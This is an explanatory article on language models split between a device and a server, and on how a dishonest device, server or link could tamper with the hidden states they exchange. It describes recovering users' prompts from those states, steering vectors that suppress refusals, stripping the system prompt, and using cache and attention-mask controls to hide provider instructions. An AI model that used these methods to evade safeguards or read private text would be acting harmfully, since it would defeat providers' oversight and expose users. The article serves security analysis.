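# Tampering with the hidden states exchanged when a language model is split between a device and a server

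## How a language model is divided between a device and a server

Split inference runs one large language model on two machines. A phone, browser or small computer near the user (the device) runs part of the model, and a remote machine (the server) runs the rest. The two exchange hidden states over a network in place of some or all of the text. Hidden states are long lists of numbers that hold the intermediate results of the model's calculation. Whoever controls the device, the server or the connection can tamper with them by sending numbers other than those the agreed computation produces. How much a tamperer can achieve depends on which party holds which part of the model, and on what is sent over the network and when.

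### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Mistral 7B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers, in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Mistral 7B. Each layer has an attention module, which mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each vector separately.

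A hidden state is the vector a model holds for one token after a given layer. It has the same length at every layer (4,096 numbers in Mistral 7B), so engineers can cut the model between any two layers without reshaping the hidden states. The cut is the point where hidden states pass between the device and the server.

The output head, a matrix applied after the last layer, turns a hidden state into one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks the next token, either by taking the one with the highest score (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random, weighted by the scores.

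A language model generates text in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt tokens together and produces the first token of the reply. In decoding, it passes the token it has just chosen through every layer to produce the next one. Attention uses information about all the earlier tokens. To avoid recomputing this at every step, each layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token it has processed, and these vectors make up the key-value cache. Each machine normally stores the cache for the layers it runs, so in a split model the device and the server each hold part of the cache that the other lacks.

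### One request in the two-part split

In the two-part split, the device runs the first layers, and the server runs the rest and produces the next token. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) defines this formally, with the device holding the first Q₁ of the model's Q layers and the server holding the remaining Q − Q₁, where Q₁ is much smaller than Q.

Suppose a user types a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The device looks up their embeddings, runs its few layers on them and sends the server 1,000 hidden states. The server runs its layers, applies the output head, picks the first token of the reply and sends it back. The device shows the token to the user, embeds it, runs it through the same first layers and sends the server one more hidden state, which the server uses to compute the second token. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

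The device is still needed after the prompt has been processed, because attention in the model's first layers uses the keys and values of the whole prompt, and that part of the cache is on the device. The server chose the new token, and in Fan and Wang's set-up it also holds a copy of the device's layers, but it could rebuild the cache only from the prompt's tokens, which the device never sent. The server therefore sends each new token to the device, which returns a hidden state. Fan and Wang analyse only the first step because, they note, each step repeats the same pattern.

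### One request in the U-shaped split

The two-part split leaves the reply in the server's hands as plain tokens. The U-shaped split keeps the reply on the device too, by giving it both ends of the model: the device runs the first layers and the last ones, and the server runs the middle. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, gives the sequence for Mistral 7B, counting its layers from 0 to 31:

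1. The device embeds the token and runs layers 0 and 1.
2. It sends the resulting hidden state to the server, with some position data.
3. The server runs layers 2 to 29, using the key-value cache it keeps for them.
4. The server returns the hidden state that comes out of layer 29.
5. The device runs layers 30 and 31 and the output head, and picks the next token.

In Cunningham's system, each message from the device starts with a short header, followed by the hidden states. The header gives the shape of the data, marks it as prompt or continuation, and can make the server cut its cache back to an earlier position. When the device sends several tokens at once, it also sends an attention mask, a grid that sets which earlier tokens each new token can draw on. The device therefore has some control over the server's memory of the conversation as well as over the hidden states.

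| | Two-part split | U-shaped split |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, device to server | One hidden state per prompt token | One hidden state per prompt token |
| Prefill, server to device | The first token of the reply | Hidden states: one per prompt token if the device runs whole final layers, the last one alone if it holds only the head |
| Each decoding step, device to server | One hidden state | One hidden state |
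| Each decoding step, server to device | One token | One hidden state |
| Who picks the token | Server | Device |

The difference in the second row also comes from attention. Whole layers on the device need the states of all prompt tokens to fill their own cache, whereas the head needs only the latest token's state.

Gu, Ye and Liu (2026) calculate in *From Prompts to Responses* that, in the U-shaped case, a prompt of n tokens and a reply of m tokens take m joint passes through the divided model. In total, the server receives n + m − 1 hidden states and produces the same number. The total is one less than n + m because the last token of the reply never needs processing. A 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token reply therefore take 300 passes and involve 1,299 hidden states in each direction.

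This count matters for tampering because each pass gives the device a chance to send something other than the correct vector. The device sends the whole prompt in the first pass, then has 299 more chances, each after receiving the reply so far. Each vector also leaves keys and values in the server's cache, so a change at one step affects later steps unless something removes it. In a U-shaped split, the server also has 300 chances to tamper with what it sends back.

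### What the traffic weighs

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 8,192 bytes, or about 8 KB, so the hidden states for a 1,000-token prompt take about 8 MB. Two bytes are enough to number a token in a vocabulary of 32,000, so a hidden state is roughly 4,000 times the size of the token it stands for. Wider models have larger hidden states. Cunningham gives 10 KB per token for a model with 12 billion parameters, 16 KB for one with 70 billion and 32 KB for one with 405 billion. With the largest of these, the 1,000-token prompt would take about 33 MB.

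Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Hat-Shaped Device-Cloud Collaborative Inference Framework for Large Language Models*, measured how long a split model takes to start replying. They put the first two layers and the head of Vicuna-7B, which has 4,096 numbers per hidden state, on a small Nvidia Jetson board and the rest on a server. With a prompt of about 2,000 tokens, the first token of the reply took 3.57 seconds, of which communication took 3.20 seconds, the server's computation 0.28 and the device's 0.09. At two bytes per number, the hidden states for 2,000 tokens come to about 16 MB. Sending them in 3.2 seconds means a rate of 5 MB a second, which is consistent with the slowest Wi-Fi uplinks in their larger experiment.

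Decoding has a different bottleneck, which is network delay. A single 8 KB vector takes less than two milliseconds to send on the same link, but each token requires a full round trip, and the time that takes depends on distance. Over a connection with a delay of about 80 milliseconds, Cunningham timed one step at 120 milliseconds, of which the network took 77, the device 26 and the server 16. Designers of split systems therefore have to deal with both the amount of data sent at the start and the delay on every later token, and most of the mechanisms in current prototypes are meant to reduce one or the other.

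### Why anyone splits a model

The most obvious reason to split a model is that the device may not have enough memory for all of it. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* (2026) reports that an uncompressed model of 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 GB, while an iPhone with 12 GB of memory gives one app only about 6 GB. Cunningham's device held only part of each model, and needed 2.0 GB for its share of Mistral 7B and 4.9 GB for its share of a 12-billion-parameter model.

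People also hope to save on servers by splitting the model, but the saving is small at the points where researchers usually split it. A device that runs two of a model's 32 layers takes about 6% of the layers off the server. To save much more, the device would have to run many more layers, which would bring back the memory problem, or do other useful work with the layers it has.

The research literature gives privacy as the main reason for splitting a model. Cunningham's examples are hospitals, defence contractors and law firms, which may not be free to send plain text to a cloud provider. But the split only guarantees that the text itself stays on the device. Recovering the input from the hidden states is called inversion, and it can work very well. In Fan and Wang's attack, the server has a copy of the device's layers and searches for embeddings that those layers turn into the hidden states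 it received. It then replaces each embedding with the nearest real token. On average across ten models and two sets of prompts, more than 95% of the words in the reconstructions were correct. Cunningham tried a weaker attack, which used a small network trained on about 880 examples and no copy of the device's layers. It recovered 59% of tokens when the model was split after two layers and 35% when it was split after eight, though results varied by about ten percent between runs. Cunningham regards these numbers as a lower bound, and that seems right.

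A vendor, in turn, may want to keep the model from the user. Fan and Wang list this protection among the advantages of splitting, because most of the parameters never leave the server.

The last two reasons can conflict. Protecting the vendor's weights requires that the device lack the server's layers, while protecting the user's text requires, more or less, that the server lack the device's layers. Cunningham says that for a public model, the privacy claim depends on the user having privately retrained the local part. A vendor who built the whole model and gave the user part of it meets the first requirement but not the second.

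### Two current systems

Xie and colleagues' system, HAT, adds speculative decoding to a U-shaped split. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass, keeping those that match its own choices. HAT builds the small model mostly from parts already on the device. For a 32-layer model, it uses the first two layers and the head, connected by a light adapter that is trained to imitate the 30 layers on the server.

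The device drafts tokens with this small model until the model's probability for the latest token drops below 0.6. It runs the drafted tokens through the two real layers and sends the resulting batch of hidden states to the server, which applies its 30 layers and returns the resulting states. The device then runs these through the head, accepts the drafted tokens up to the first mismatch with the full model's choices, and uses the full model's token there. One round trip can therefore yield several tokens. While it waits, the device starts drafting the next batch based on a guess about the result of the check.

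In HAT, the device splits a long prompt into chunks and uploads each one while the server is still computing on the previous one. The server sets the chunk size so that uploading a chunk takes about as long as the server's queueing and computation time, divided among its graphics processors.

Xie and colleagues tested HAT on 30 Jetson boards, connected over Wi-Fi to a workstation with eight graphics processors. At six requests a second on a mixed set of tasks, the first token arrived after 384 milliseconds on average, against 646 for a plain U-shaped split. Overall, they report that HAT shortened the wait for the first token by 41% to 54% and the gaps between later tokens by 41% to 77%, compared with other systems that were all U-shaped. The results show that HAT is a good way to run a U-shaped split, but not whether it could match a service that simply takes text. In the group's preliminary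 test, the plain U-shaped split was slower than sending text to the cloud, both for the first token and for later ones.

Cunningham's system, from February 2026, is designed for longer distances between the device and the server. The device is a desktop computer with an RTX 3090 graphics card, and the server is a rented A100, a data-centre processor, reached over the internet. The device uses lookahead decoding, which needs no separate small model, to get more tokens from each round trip. It collects short sequences of tokens that appeared during earlier steps, offers them as guesses, and sends hidden states for 9 to 17 positions at once, instead of the one sent in sequential decoding. The server has to discard what it cached for failed guesses, which is the purpose of the cut-back instruction in the message header.

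The gain was modest. On average the device accepted 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per round trip, and speed on Mistral 7B rose from 8.3 tokens a second to at most 9.3, with better results on code than on ordinary prose. On another provider's faster link, Cunningham reports 13 to 17 tokens a second. The same desktop card running all 32 layers by itself reached about 39. A user with that card would therefore do better in every respect to run a model of this size locally, and the design makes practical sense only for models too big for the card. Cunningham estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model would run at 6 to 7 tokens a second without lookahead.

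### What is deployed

Consumer products that divide work between a phone and the cloud mostly divide it by request. Xie and colleagues describe Apple Intelligence as a small model on the device that handles simple or sensitive requests and a large model in the cloud that handles the rest. cloudmagazin (2026) considers the real skill in Apple's design to be the routing logic, which decides when to compute locally and when remotely. PrismML compressed its Bonsai 27B model to about 3.9 GB so that all of it fits on a phone, and it foresees hybrid systems that pass only the hardest steps to a cloud model. Zhu, Chen and Iyengar (2026) write in *Blazing fast on-device GenAI with LiteRT-LM* that Google's on-device engine, which runs models locally, is used in Chrome, ChromeOS and the Pixel Watch. None of these arrangements, as their makers and the press describe them, splits a model between two layers.

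Telecom standards allow this two-part split. Under clause 6.40 of the 5G service requirements, reproduced in iTecSpec's *6.40 AI/ML model transfer in 5GS*, a device may run a model up to a particular layer and send the intermediate data to a machine in the network, which runs the rest and returns the result. *23.501v20.2.0*, the architecture document from the mobile standards body 3GPP, lists splitting AI operations among the functions the 5G core can support. However, clause 6.40 is aimed at speech, image and video recognition, and a standard that allows something is poor evidence that anyone sells it.

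The installable software that splits language models by layers comes from volunteer and hobby projects. Petals lets a user load a small part of a large model and join a network of strangers who serve the other parts. Its developers advertise up to 6 tokens a second on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. SwarmLLM is a newer project of the same kind, which its developers still described as alpha in September 2026. By default it chains machines that each hold some of the layers. An optional mode gives the requester the first and last pieces, so that no remote machine handles readable text, but this adds about one round trip per token. SwarmLLM's performance figures come from its developers. Ganglani (2026), in *Phone as GPU for Local LLM*, describes a hobbyist version in which a desktop computer uses a phone to help run a model. UC Irvine's *Splitting a large AI across several devices* points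 to research on spreading one model over several smartphones without the cloud.

As of October 2026, public sources describe prototypes, volunteer networks and a standard, but no phone, browser or edge product that sends a language model's hidden states to a company's server. A vendor could run one without documenting it. Two related practices send similar vectors over the network without splitting the language model. Some serving software accepts precomputed embeddings from clients, and a device can run an image encoder and send only the output. Apart from these practices, experiments on tampering mostly concern designs that somebody might deploy. Volunteer networks are the exception, because the machines at the other end already belong to strangers.

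### What a position adds

The papers that describe these protocols mostly focus on what an onlooker could learn. Fan and Wang, Gu and colleagues, and Cunningham all assume a server that computes correctly but tries to read the user's text. Cunningham mentions that a malicious cloud could return corrupted hidden states, but treats defending against this as out of scope. None of them considers a malicious device.

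Alarming demonstrations of tampering are easy to produce, because changing the numbers inside a model changes its output. A fair test of whether tampering is a security problem is to list everything the attacker could do without altering any hidden states, and then count as a gain only what tampering adds to that list or makes much easier.

A device user might tamper with the hidden states so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. If the model is open-weight, the user gains little beyond the use of someone else's hardware, because they could have downloaded the model and modified it themselves. If the server's layers are secret, the user could otherwise only have written prompts, so demonstrating the same attack matters more, provided that no prompt works as well.

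The natural comparison for a server is an ordinary chatbot provider, who can already send back any text. In the two-part split, the server still picks every token, so it has no need to falsify hidden states, and it returns none. In the U-shaped split, the server has to act through the device's final layers, and the question is whether this ever lets it do something that a provider who writes the reply directly could not. A link attacker is a third party who can read and change the traffic between device and server. The baseline is what they could do to an ordinary encrypted chat, which is little more than delaying the traffic or cutting it off as long as the encryption holds.

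## How an altered hidden state differs from an edited prompt

Tampering by a device user should be judged against what the user could achieve by editing the prompt. Tampering appears to have several advantages: the device can send vectors that match no token, a program can use gradients to search for effective vectors, the server receives no text to filter, and the device can intervene again at each step of the reply. Some of these advantages are smaller than they first appear, and none of them shows whether a well-chosen prompt could have had the same effect.

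### Seventeen bits against 65,536

Each token in a prompt comes from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, about the size of Llama 3.1 8B's, each token carries log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each carries 65,536 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much. After any given text, an honest device can send only one of 128,256 vectors at the next position, while a dishonest device can send any of 2 to the power 65,536.

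Not all of the extra bits add influence over the reply. Some bit patterns encode infinities or invalid numbers. Vectors that differ only in the last bit of one entry nearly always lead to the same reply, and a vector far from anything the model encountered in training tends to produce garbage or no output. Comparing the vector with a single token also overstates its advantage, because users can type as many tokens as the model accepts. There are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than vectors of this size with 16-bit entries.

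### Searching with gradients

The larger practical advantage may be that vectors are easier to search than tokens. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to a vector moves the output most, so a program can start from the original vector and improve it a little at a time. Tokens can't be changed gradually. The gradient may point towards a better embedding, but usually no token has that embedding.

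In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis on small open-weight models, Akar (2026) measured how much the restriction to real tokens limits an edited prompt. The experiments used steering, which means adding a chosen vector to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. To make a model answer English questions in German, Akar averaged the differences between the hidden states of German texts and those of their English counterparts, then added the resulting vector at the formatting tokens between the user's text and the reply. Akar recorded the resulting hidden states at four layers, then searched for 20 extra tokens at the end of the prompt that would produce the same states without the vector.

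One version of the search used real tokens. At each of 250 steps, the program used the gradient to shortlist replacements, tried 512 swaps and kept the best. The other version used 20 free vectors in place of tokens and adjusted them by following the gradient. With the steering vector at strength 1, the free vectors got German answers from Gemma-2-2B on 97% of 30 prompts, and the real tokens on 53%. When Akar replaced each free vector with the nearest real token, the model gave no German answers. At strength 2, the free vectors got German answers on 93% of prompts and the tokens on 87%. On Qwen3-1.7B at that strength, the free vectors did worse than the tokens (70% against 97%) because many replies were empty.

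Searching with gradients requires the weights of every layer between the altered vector and the result, which are available for an open-weight model. If the server's layers are secret, the user has to learn from the server's replies by trial and error, or prepare the attack on a similar model and hope that it carries over. Text is easier to transfer because anyone can paste the same words into any model, while a vector does not fit a model whose hidden states have a different length. Akar's results suggest that the wording matters a lot. A string of tokens found on Gemma-2-2B made the larger Gemma-2-9B respond in German on only 5% of prompts. When another language model rewrote the string as readable text halfway through the search, the final version worked on all 30 test prompts.

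### Text for a filter to read

An ordinary chat service can scan the user's text before the model runs and log it. The server in a split model receives hidden states instead of text, whether or not the device is honest. If the device is honest, the hidden states correspond to a text, which a server with a copy of the device's layers can recover. Altered hidden states may not correspond to any text that anyone could have typed, in which case a filter would have nothing to check even after a perfect inversion.

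The server can filter the reply as usual in the two-part split, but not in the U-shaped split, where it sees neither the prompt nor the reply.

### Acting at every step

A device in a split model can tamper with the hidden states at each step of generating a reply, whereas someone typing a prompt has to wait for the reply to finish before typing again.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compare changing a vector with adding a word, within one attention head. The head outputs a weighted average of the value vectors of earlier tokens. Each token's weight depends on how well its key matches the query, a vector computed from the current token. Adding a word to the prompt adds one more value to the average. Altering the last existing token instead gives the same output if that token's new weight equals the sum of the two tokens' weights and its new value equals the weighted average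 of their values. Zhu and Zhu prove that such a change exists whenever some direction alters the token's key score without altering its value.

The match is exact for the query that defined it and for a family of others. For queries outside that family, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from it, and an accurate match is harder when there are more words to imitate. The theorem assumes that the rest of the context is fixed, and Zhu and Zhu do not claim that it extends to a whole model. It does show why tampering and prompting can resemble each other, since both change the information that later tokens attend to.

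That resemblance led them to try steering only a short span, starting at the last prompt token, and then stopping. Across four models and five tasks, this short intervention often kept much of the effect of steering every token, sometimes with a single altered position, and did less damage to the model's general abilities. It even affected how a model formatted its final answer after a long stretch of reasoning. The 299 extra chances to tamper during a 300-token reply may therefore add less than one might expect. However, those experiments steered in a fixed way, and a device that adapted its changes to the reply would make fuller use of its access.

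### Different prompts give different hidden states

Whether a vector corresponds to a text depends on how the model maps prompts to hidden states. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one, this map is injective for standard language models, meaning that different prompts always give different hidden states at the last token.

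The argument fixes two different prompts, s and s′, and varies the model's parameters θ. Let r(s; θ) be the last-token state for prompt s, and let h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖² be the squared distance between the two states. The prompts collide exactly where h is zero. Every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that it is smooth and equals its own power series near each point, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as two curved surfaces that cross meet along a thin line.

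One choice of parameters with nonzero h is then enough to rule out h being zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, h is nonzero when the layers do nothing, so that the state is just the embedding plus position, and the two tokens have different embeddings. If they differ earlier, h is nonzero when one attention head attends almost entirely to the position where they first differ. The parameters that cause collisions therefore have zero volume, and a model with randomly drawn initial parameters has probability zero of starting with a collision. Each step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of parameters but cannot squash a region with volume into a set with none, so the probability stays zero after any finite amount of training. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

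Nikolaou and colleagues point out that someone could build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding. The proof also assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round. At 16 bits, the counting above guarantees collisions. There are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than there are vectors, so some of those prompts must share a last-token state. This matters little for split inference, because the server receives a state for every token. The full sequence has 65,536 bits for every 17 bits of text, which is more than enough for different prompts to have different states.

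Nobody has found two prompts that produce the same hidden state at ordinary precision. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, around 5 billion pairs, and no two matched in any of the models they tested. They counted two states as equal only if the distance between them was below one millionth. The smallest distance in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. The states are closest together in the early layers, where designers of split systems usually divide the model. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again, no two states matched.

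Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the theory to every layer and then rounded the hidden states, as a split system might do to save bandwidth. On Llama 3 and Qwen models, 8-bit rounding caused no collisions among the sampled prompts, and 4-bit rounding caused a small number, mostly in deeper layers. If the closest two states are a distance m apart, they remain distinguishable if rounding moves each by less than m/2, but larger errors can make them coincide.

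### SipIt, one token at a time

Injectivity alone shows only that a prompt is recoverable in principle. To recover it in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm called SipIt, which uses the fact that a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The algorithm needs the hidden state of every token at some layer, along with a copy of the model up to that layer. It proceeds as follows:

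1. For the first position, it runs candidate tokens through the layers and compares each result with the first received state.
2. When a candidate's state matches within a small tolerance, it records that token.
3. For the second position, it puts each candidate after the recorded token, runs the pair through the layers and compares the result with the second received state.
4. It continues in this way, always building on the tokens already found, until it reaches the last state.

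Suppose the vocabulary is "red", "green" and "blue", and the prompt is "green red". SipIt tries the three words in the first position, and only "green" matches the first hidden state. It then tries "green red", "green green" and "green blue", and only "green red" matches the second. This takes at most six trials. In general, recovering a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V entries takes at most T × V trials, while trying every whole prompt would take V^T. For ten tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, SipIt needs at most 320,000 trials, compared with about 10^45 for trying every whole prompt.

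SipIt usually needs far fewer trials because it uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. On a version of Mistral 7B with its weights compressed to 4 bits, it tested an average of about 60 candidates per token, or 0.19% of the vocabulary. It recovered all 50 ten-token test prompts exactly, taking an average of 112 seconds each. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has a larger vocabulary, it also made no errors but took 549 seconds. With the small model GPT-2, it recovered 20-token prompts in 28 seconds, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour. Errors in the received states do not affect recovery as long as each is smaller than half the gap between the two closest candidates.

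SipIt tests real tokens, so it recovers every token when the hidden states are unaltered. Fan and Wang's attack instead searches for embeddings and rounds them to tokens. A server that has the device's layers could use SipIt to check the hidden states it receives.

### States that no prompt produces

There are only finitely many prompts, so the map from prompts to hidden states is not surjective, meaning that some hidden states are not produced by any prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves the stronger result that the vectors people use for steering almost surely lead to states that no prompt produces.

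In their definition, the steered state at position i is what the model computes from the earlier steered states and the current token, plus λv, where v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. They prove three theorems:

- If v is random, the probability that a steered state equals any state from any prompt is zero.
- If v is a difference of means, the same holds. This is the usual recipe, in which the researcher subtracts the average hidden state for one set of prompts from the average for a contrasting set.
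- If an adversary picks v to make the steered state at one position equal a state from some other prompt, the two sequences almost surely part again at the next position.

We would not expect a random shift to land exactly on one of finitely many points, so the result for random vectors is close to common sense. Difference-of-means vectors needed a further argument because they come from the model itself and are not independent of its states. Mishra and colleagues show that such a vector is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so the distance between a steered state and a prompt's state is real-analytic and the argument from injectivity still applies. They assume only that each set has at least two prompts, that the prompts vary in length, and that they do not all share the same token at the same position.

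Mishra and colleagues tested three small chat models (Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B) with two steering vectors. One vector weakened the models' trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the other gave replies a malicious tone. They ran SipIt on both the ordinary and the steered states, using ten prompts for each vector. SipIt recovered every prompt from the ordinary states. On the steered states, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt because no token matched closely enough. A version of the Llama model compressed to 4 bits gave similar results.

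They then had SipIt accept the nearest token even though it did not match. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and otherwise the result differed at only a few positions. Strengthening the steering vector did not change this. When they ran the recovered prompt normally, the model always gave its unsteered reply. A server that used nearest matches to fill in the prompt text missing from its log would therefore record an innocent-looking request, and the only trace of the steering would be the distance between the received vector and the nearest unaltered one.

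SipIt looks only for prompts of the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried much longer ones. They put between 1 and 64 worked examples of the steered behaviour before each test request and measured the distance between the model's ordinary hidden states and the steered ones. Adding examples never reduced the distance. It grew steadily on the Llama model, even though 32 or 64 examples were enough to change its replies, and was roughly flat or rose a little on the other two models.

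This is weaker evidence than the SipIt result. A long run of examples changes a hidden state in many ways unrelated to the behaviour in question, and the overall distance includes all of them. A prompt could move the state in the same direction as the steering vector and still leave it further away.

### Exact equality and similar behaviour

The theorems are about exact equality, so they do not show that a state no prompt can produce will have unusual effects. Suppose an honest device rounds its hidden states to 8 bits before sending them. The rounded vectors will almost never equal anything the model computes at full precision, so strictly speaking no prompt produces them, but they still represent the user's prompt and lead to much the same reply. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work how close steered states come to those of real prompts and how rounding affects the theory.

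Their conclusion probably still holds after rounding, at least for short prompts. If the last-token states of all 1,000-token prompts were scattered evenly over the 16-bit vectors, the chance that an arbitrary vector matched one would be about 1 in 2^48,567. Real states are not scattered evenly, so this is only a rough guide.

A prompt can sometimes produce nearly the same replies as an altered hidden state without matching that state exactly. Akar's German experiment gives the clearest evidence. At strength 2, the steering vector produced German answers from Gemma-2-2B on 90% of the 30 prompts, and the text found to imitate it worked on 86.7%, one prompt fewer. On three other models, the text worked on between 97% and 100% of prompts. The replies were nearly the same even though the text only approximated the target states, and free vectors came closer to those states than any real tokens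 did. However, the vector was applied only at the tokens just before the reply, not during the reply itself, and German is an easy case because anyone can get it from a chatbot by asking. Text was a much less complete substitute for a vector that weakened refusal behaviour, and Akar found that closely matching the hidden states did not guarantee the behaviour.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared the hidden states produced by a prompt with those produced by steering methods trained to mimic a prompt. It reports that methods that steer at every layer could come close to the prompted states while using quite different vectors from one another, so similar states do not imply the same mechanism.

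A model can also produce the same text with different hidden states. Mishra and colleagues asked the Llama model to copy out a text that it had earlier written under steering. It copied the text word for word, but its hidden states at those words differed from the steered ones.

### Which tampering a prompt could imitate

The theorems cover steering, which adds the same vector at every position. A dishonest device can instead change the state at each position differently. It can also send exactly the states that another prompt would produce, by computing them honestly for that prompt. Tampering therefore ranges from changes equivalent to editing the prompt to changes that no prompt could produce.

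| What the device does | Does some token sequence give the same states? | Could a typed prompt get the same reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps a token of the prompt before embedding it | Yes, exactly | Yes, by typing the other token |
| Swaps a token of the reply before embedding it | Yes, exactly | Only if the service lets users write part of the reply |
| Mixes states from two different prompts | Almost surely not | Untested |
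| Adds a steering vector | Almost surely not | Sometimes, depending on the behaviour |
| Sends vectors found by gradient search | Almost surely not | Unknown in general |

Swapping a prompt token before it is embedded has the same effect as editing the prompt. If the user types "cat" and the device embeds "dog", the server receives exactly what it would have received if the user had typed "dog". The swap would matter only if someone other than the person typing controlled the device.

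When a model is split in two, the device can embed a different reply token from the one the server picked, and the model then continues as though it had written the device's token. The resulting states are prompt-reachable, meaning that some sequence of tokens produces them when the model runs normally, but an ordinary chat user may have no way to enter that sequence. The user may also be unable to enter the special tokens that mark where the system's instructions end and the user's text begins. A chat service normally inserts these itself, but in a split model the device does it. Control of the token sequence can therefore give a device abilities that a chat user lacks, even if every state it sends is prompt-reachable. A server that accepted raw token numbers from users would give them the same control.

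By mixing hidden states from different prompts, a device can send a sequence that no single prompt could produce, even though each state comes from a real prompt. Suppose it sends the first five states from one prompt and the sixth from another that begins differently. After the first layer, the mapping from text to hidden state is injective, so each state identifies the whole text up to that point, and the fifth and sixth states imply different beginnings. If the model were split right after the embedding table, where each vector depends only on its own token, the mixture would just be another prompt. A device that alters the attention mask can also create combinations that never arise when the model reads text normally.

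Whether a prompt could get the same reply as steering or a freely searched vector depends on the behaviour and on the model. Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple text-based attack on refusal behaviour in seven models. On most of them, the text attack worked nearly as often as steering. On one, which had undergone extra safety training, the text attack never worked and steering usually did. In a case like this, tampering could give a device user replies that prompting could not, although the failure of one text attack does not show that every prompt would fail.

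## What a dishonest device user gains from altering the states sent to the server

A dishonest device user holds only a few of the model's layers and can change the hidden states only at the cut, whereas researchers who have overcome a model's refusals by steering had the whole model and could change its hidden states at any layer. How much the user gains depends on which of the provider's protections run on the device, what the user could have done with the model without tampering, and how deep in the model its refusals form.

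### Four safeguards and who controls them

A hosted chat model usually has four protections against misuse: a filter on the user's text, a system prompt that puts the provider's instructions before that text, the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a filter on the reply. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, class filters as parts of the application outside the model, and argue that testers have to attack the whole application. Splitting a model moves some parts of that application onto the user's machine.

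The input filter has no text to check, even when the device is honest. The provider could ask for the text as well, but users would then lose the privacy that most designs are meant to provide, and a dishonest device could send the text of one request with the hidden states of another. Running the filter on the device doesn't help, because the user can switch it off. Tampering therefore gives the user little extra help in evading the input filter.

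A dishonest device user can remove or replace the provider's system prompt, which a chat user cannot do. An ordinary chat service adds the system prompt to the user's text on its own server, but in a split model the device embeds every token. The resulting states are ones that some prompt could produce, so a check for unnatural vectors would not detect the change.

The effect of removing the system prompt depends on the model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) weakened the refusal behaviour of open-weight chat models and then tried 159 harmful requests from a standard test set, HarmBench. The altered Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of them under its default system prompt and 79.9% without one, while the altered Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% and 74.8%. Across 12 different system prompts, the altered Llama-2 complied with 30.0%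 on average, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and the altered Qwen with 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. These models had already lost much of their refusal behaviour, so the figures don't show how removing the system prompt would affect an intact one.

A provider could protect its instructions by running them through the whole model itself and keeping the resulting keys and values in the server's cache. The user's tokens would then attend to the instructions in every server layer, whatever hidden states the device sent. But in a protocol like Cunningham's, the device also sets the attention mask and can make the server truncate its cache. Unless the server limited these controls, the device could use them to hide or delete the instructions.

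In the two-part split, the server can still filter the output, but less effectively than in an ordinary service. An ordinary provider can hold back a reply until the filter has checked all of it. A split server must send each token to the device to get the hidden state for the next one, so its filter can cut a harmful reply short but can't recall the tokens already sent. In the U-shaped split, any output filter has to run on the device.

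Refusal behaviour comes from the model's weights. Most of these are on the server, where the device can't edit them. The device can only change the hidden states that go into the server's layers.

### What the user could have done anyway

If the whole model is open-weight and the server only runs its share of the layers, as in a volunteer network, tampering gains the user mainly computing power, because they could cheaply alter their own copy of the model. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost of removing refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. The server is useful to someone with a phone, since the model may be ten times too big for it, but a rented graphics processor would do the same job.

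If the server's layers are secret, a user would gain something real by tampering with the hidden states to get a reply that no prompt could produce. Secrecy also makes such a reply harder to get, because the user can't compute gradients through those layers. An attack developed on another model may not transfer, since there is no reason for separately trained models to represent the same ideas with the same coordinates, even when their hidden states have the same length. An attack would transfer best if the vendor had built its secret model by further training a public one.

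Mishra and colleagues caution that a successful steering attack on an open-weight model does not by itself show a risk in closed models, whose users can only enter text. This is less reassuring under split inference, where users can also alter the hidden states their devices send to the server. Verma and colleagues group attacks by the access they need. They place the manipulation of activations among the attacks that need internal access to the model, and so are more likely to come from insiders or intelligence agencies. A vendor that split a secret model between device and server would give every customer a limited form of that access.

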